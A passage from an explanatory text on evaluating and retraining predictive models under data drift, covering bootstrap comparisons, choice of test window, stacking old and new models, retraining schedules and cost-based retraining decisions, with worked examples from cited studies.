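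AUROC isn't an average over patients, so the interval for the difference between the models needs a different calculation. The hospital can draw a random sample of its test patients with replacement, compute both models' AUROCs on that sample, record the difference and repeat this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. If the same people come back often, the hospital should sample people rather than visits. None of these intervals includes random variation between training runs, which the hospital can measure only by repeating the training.

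With enough patients, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so monitoring systems can trigger updates with no clinical value, as Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) warn in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*. The hospital should therefore decide in advance how large a gain would justify a change. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, set such a threshold when comparing retraining policies. A difference in accuracy had to exceed two percentage points and also be large enough relative to the variation between runs. In one set of 54 comparisons, nine were statistically significant, but all nine differences were below 1.5 points.

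The test should measure calibration as well as AUROC, and it should compare the new model with a recalibrated version of the old one. Otherwise the new model can score better just because it has the right base rate, which the hospital could have corrected in the old model by changing one number.

An overall gain can hide a loss for some patients, so results for subgroups matter, but they are much less certain than the overall result. The confidence interval for a group of 400 patients is five times as wide as the one for 10,000. If a hospital checks 20 groups at the 95% level, it should expect about one to show a difference by chance. It makes sense to choose the important groups beforehand and to treat a surprising loss in another group as a reason to collect more data.

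A backtest uses tidy stored records, so the last step is a silent trial on live data. The new model makes predictions and the hospital records them, but staff see only the old model's. The trial can reveal that a laboratory result arrives too late to be useful, or that a field has a different name in the live system. It has to last until the outcomes are known. If staff act on the old model's predictions, their actions can still alter the data used to compare the models.

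### How far back to test

A comparison on last month's patients alone may be too noisy, but one on the last three years may describe conditions that no longer exist. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, developed a method that chooses the length of the test period from the data. It resembles the doubling rule for training windows, but the models are already trained and only the test data vary:

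1. For every case, subtract one model's error from the other's.
2. Average these differences over the latest month, the latest two months, and so on.
3. For each window, calculate an allowance for chance, which shrinks as the window gets longer.
4. Compare each window's average with that of every shorter window. If they differ by more than their two allowances combined, count the largest excess as evidence of drift.
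5. Choose the window with the smallest sum of drift and allowance, and prefer the model with the lower average error in that window.

Suppose a new model has been 1 percentage point more accurate than the old one since a change of treatment three months ago, and was 1 point less accurate before that. There are 10,000 cases a month, and one model is right and the other wrong in 4% of them. If the allowance is two standard errors and the monthly averages happen to be exact, the method gives these figures, in percentage points:

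| Window | New model's average lead | Allowance for chance | Evidence of drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 months | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 6 months | 0.0 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 12 months | −0.5 | 0.12 | 1.15 | 1.27 |

The method chooses three months and correctly prefers the new model. A test on the full year would have favoured the old one.

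With 1,000 cases a month, the allowances are about three times as large, and the same method selects a seven-month window. Over that window, the new model trails the old one by an average of 0.14 points, so the hospital would wrongly keep the old model. The theorem requires an allowance larger than two standard errors, which makes the method even slower to detect a change. A small hospital that knows its treatment changed three months ago should use that knowledge instead of leaving the choice to the algorithm.

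Han and colleagues prove that, whatever the pattern of drift, the error of the estimate is as small as the bound for the best window, up to a logarithmic factor. They assume that cases are independent and that errors fall within a fixed range. An unusually hard month makes both models look worse but may leave the difference between them unchanged, so the method can often use a longer window for the difference than for either model's score alone. To choose among many models, Han and colleagues compare them in pairs in a knockout tournament.

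### The options

Replacing the old model is only one of several possible outcomes of the test:

| Option | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | The new one shows no useful gain, or the latest data come from a temporary event | Nobody notices when it does become outdated |
| Recalibrate it | It still ranks cases well, but its predictions are too high or too low overall | The relation between inputs and outcome has changed too |
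| Refit on a recent window | A lasting change has occurred and many cases have accumulated since | Too few cases, especially of rare outcomes |
| Refit on everything | Change is slow, cases are scarce and the records are compatible | Slow adjustment when conditions change |
| Combine old and new models | The old data are still partly relevant, but the new data are too few to stand alone | Two models to maintain, and extra data needed to weight them |

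A hospital can also combine the options by refitting on all the data to learn the effects of age and illness, then recalibrating on the latest year, as in the temporal recalibration of the cancer models. If neither model is good enough, it can switch both off, which Davis and colleagues list as a possible response to user complaints.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, tested a combination of old and new models that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They used 141,696 hospital stays at the University of Kansas Medical Center. The old model learned from 2010 and 2011, and for each year from 2012 to 2017 they built a combined model as follows:

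1. Continue training the old boosted-tree model on the new year's data.
2. Train a second model on the new year's data alone.
3. Fit a logistic regression that takes the two predictions as its inputs.

Combining models in this way is called stacking. The last step sets the log-odds of kidney injury to

a + b × (adapted old model's prediction) + c × (new model's prediction).

If there is too little new data to produce a useful second model, c should come out near zero, and b should be near zero if the old model is obsolete.

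When the stacked model could use all of the training data from each new year, its AUROC for kidney injury of any severity ranged from 0.783 to 0.828 over the six years. With only a quarter of those data, it ranged from 0.759 to 0.804. Zhang and colleagues report that, with this smaller amount, the stacked model's AUROC averaged 0.03 higher than that of the model refitted on new data alone and 0.02 higher than that of the unchanged old model. The old model also beat the refitted one from 2012 to 2014 and lost to it from 2015 to 2017, as one would expect if a small new dataset produces a better model than a large old one only after enough drift.

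With the full data, the paper gives an average lead of 0.04 over the refitted model and 0.02 over the old one. That would put the old model 0.02 ahead of the refitted one, which contradicts the paper's statement that the refitted model did better in all six years. The two leads may have been swapped. For the most severe kind of injury, which affected only 150 to 240 patients a year, the old and refitted models performed about equally even with the full data.

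The stacked model's advantage is probably smaller than it looks. Zhang and colleagues tested it on patients from the same year as its new training data, but a hospital would have to use it on patients from the following year. They didn't measure calibration, and they didn't compare the stacked model with a single model trained on the old and new records together. The stacked model was the only one of the three that used both sets of records, so its lead may come from having more data. The study therefore supports keeping old records more strongly than it supports stacking.

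Scotland also combines an old and a new model, giving doctors the higher of the two scores. The rule is meant to protect patients from the effects of altered training data rather than to improve accuracy.

### When to retrain

If nothing drifts, the only reason to retrain is that more data have accumulated, and a few retrainings are enough. In *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates*, Sima, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose retraining each time the dataset doubles, after 1, 2, 4, 8 cases and so on, so that the model in use has always learned from at least about half of the data so far. They prove that its total error is at most twice that of a model retrained after every case, if more data never make the model worse on average and some model of the chosen type fits the data perfectly. For 1,000 cases, this takes about ten retrainings instead of 1,000.

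With drift, the choice is usually between a fixed schedule and retraining when something seems wrong. Dasari compared the two in 3,933 simulated runs, with a limited number of retrainings and a delay while each new model was trained and installed. (This isn't label delay, since the simulation reveals every outcome right after the prediction.) One policy retrained at regular intervals, one when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and one when ADWIN, a drift detector, found a significant difference between earlier and later errors. In the main artificial dataset, the relation between inputs and outcome changed halfway through 10,000 cases. The table gives the average accuracy after that point, in percent, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings:

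| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular intervals | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

Regular retraining clearly did better after a sudden or gradual change in the data. When the data switched back and forth every 1,000 cases, the error threshold did better, but that difference could be due to chance.

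The threshold policy failed mainly because it had used up most of its retrainings before anything changed. The normal error rate was 23.8%, and the policy retrained when the rate over the latest 200 cases passed 27%. The standard error of a rate measured on 200 cases is about 3 points, so the threshold was only about one standard error above normal, and chance would often trigger retraining. Measuring the rate over more cases might have changed the ranking. ADWIN had the opposite problem and often missed gradual change.

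The delay matters most when it is longer than the interval between retrainings. With 20 retrainings planned at intervals of 500 cases and a delay of 520 cases, every second retraining had to be skipped because the previous one hadn't finished. But a longer delay helped the threshold policy by stopping it from wasting retrainings early on. After a sudden change, the policy's accuracy was 49.3% with the shortest delay in the main comparison and 71.7% with the longest.

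When the model also adjusted itself slightly after every case, no retraining policy was meaningfully better than never retraining. On loan-default data, the model was 71.5% accurate without retraining and 70.2% accurate with regular retraining, because each retraining used a small set of recent loans and lost what the model had learned before. These results are for a linear model that learns each outcome immediately, which no real lender could do.

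Data can also drift without harming predictions. Dasari considered a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions in which 190 of 428 inputs had shifted significantly, but rejected it because the model's performance didn't consistently fall. Retraining whenever the inputs changed would have cost money in this case for no clear benefit.

### Weighing the gain against the cost

None of those three policies considers what retraining costs or how much it is likely to help. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, combine the two in one quantity:

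total cost = c × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods).

Here c is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. Suppose a company makes 1,000 predictions a month, each error costs $10 and retraining costs $2,000. Then c is 2,000/10,000 = 0.2. Retraining recovers its cost if it lowers the error rate by 5 percentage points for four months, or by 1 point for twenty months.

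Nobody knows those future error rates, so Regol and colleagues forecast them. They record how each past model performed on later data and fit a simple regression to the results, using the model's training date, the test date, the time between them and a measure of how far the data have shifted. The regression predicts the errors of the current model and of models not yet trained, with a range of uncertainty. The method retrains if doing so lowers the 95th percentile of the total cost, so a lower average cost is not enough on its own.

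On data about electricity prices in Australia, they compared it with ADWIN and with CARA, an earlier method that also takes cost into account. "Perfect foresight" is the best schedule for someone who knows all the future error rates:

| Method | Retrainings, c = 0.9 | Total cost, c = 0.9 | Retrainings, c = 0.1 | Total cost, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
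| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The forecasting method almost never retrained when retraining was expensive, and it came close to the lowest possible cost. It retrained less than half as often as it should have when retraining was cheap. ADWIN retrained equally often in both cases because it does not factor in the cost of retraining.

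The forecasting method had the lowest average cost across a range of values of c on six of seven datasets, and CARA was slightly better on the seventh, flight delays. The forecasting method's advantage over the next best method was 18% on wildlife photographs, 5% on electricity prices and less than 0.1% on fake restaurant reviews. It relies on past models' performance having changed in a regular way over time, so it can't anticipate something like a pandemic.

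A different calculation applies when a company gets a new kind of data, such as a lender that gains access to applicants' bank transactions. Its old records don't contain them, so a model that uses them must start with few cases. Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenger*, study when the lender should switch to the new model, give up on it or keep collecting data. If the new model's shortfall shrinks as t^(−α) after t days of data, and the lender will use the model it chooses until day T, then waiting longer costs about t days of benefit and leaves a shortfall of about T × t^(−α). The sum is smallest when t is proportional to

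T^(1/(1+α)).

If constants are ignored, a lender with a horizon of 1,000 days should decide after about 32 days if α is 1, or after about 100 days if the model learns more slowly and α is 0.5. In a credit-scoring test, rules based only on current scores sometimes rejected a promising model too early because the first estimates were noisy. A rule that also used the new model's rate of improvement was more reliable. But a model that improves very slowly may not be worth waiting for, even if it would eventually outperform the old one.

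### Forecasts that keep changing

Retraining also shifts forecasts and forces shops to revise their orders, a drawback that accuracy doesn't measure. Zanotti measures this instability as the average percentage change between successive forecasts for the same date. Some of the change is useful because each new forecast uses more recent sales, but some comes only from replacing one model with another.

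Besides the two retail datasets, Zanotti tested 2,557 daily series from finance, economics and other fields. On all three datasets, these changes stayed about the same size or shrank when models that learn from many series at once were retrained less often, and point accuracy fell by less than 5% even without any retraining. The predicted ranges for daily data were about equally stable under every retraining schedule.

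When models fitted to one series at a time were retrained less often, their forecasts changed less but became less accurate. Stability is only worth having if accuracy holds up, since a forecast that never changes is perfectly stable even if it is wrong. For models that learn from many series, Zanotti suggests retraining every three to four weeks on daily data and at intervals of up to eight weeks on weekly data.
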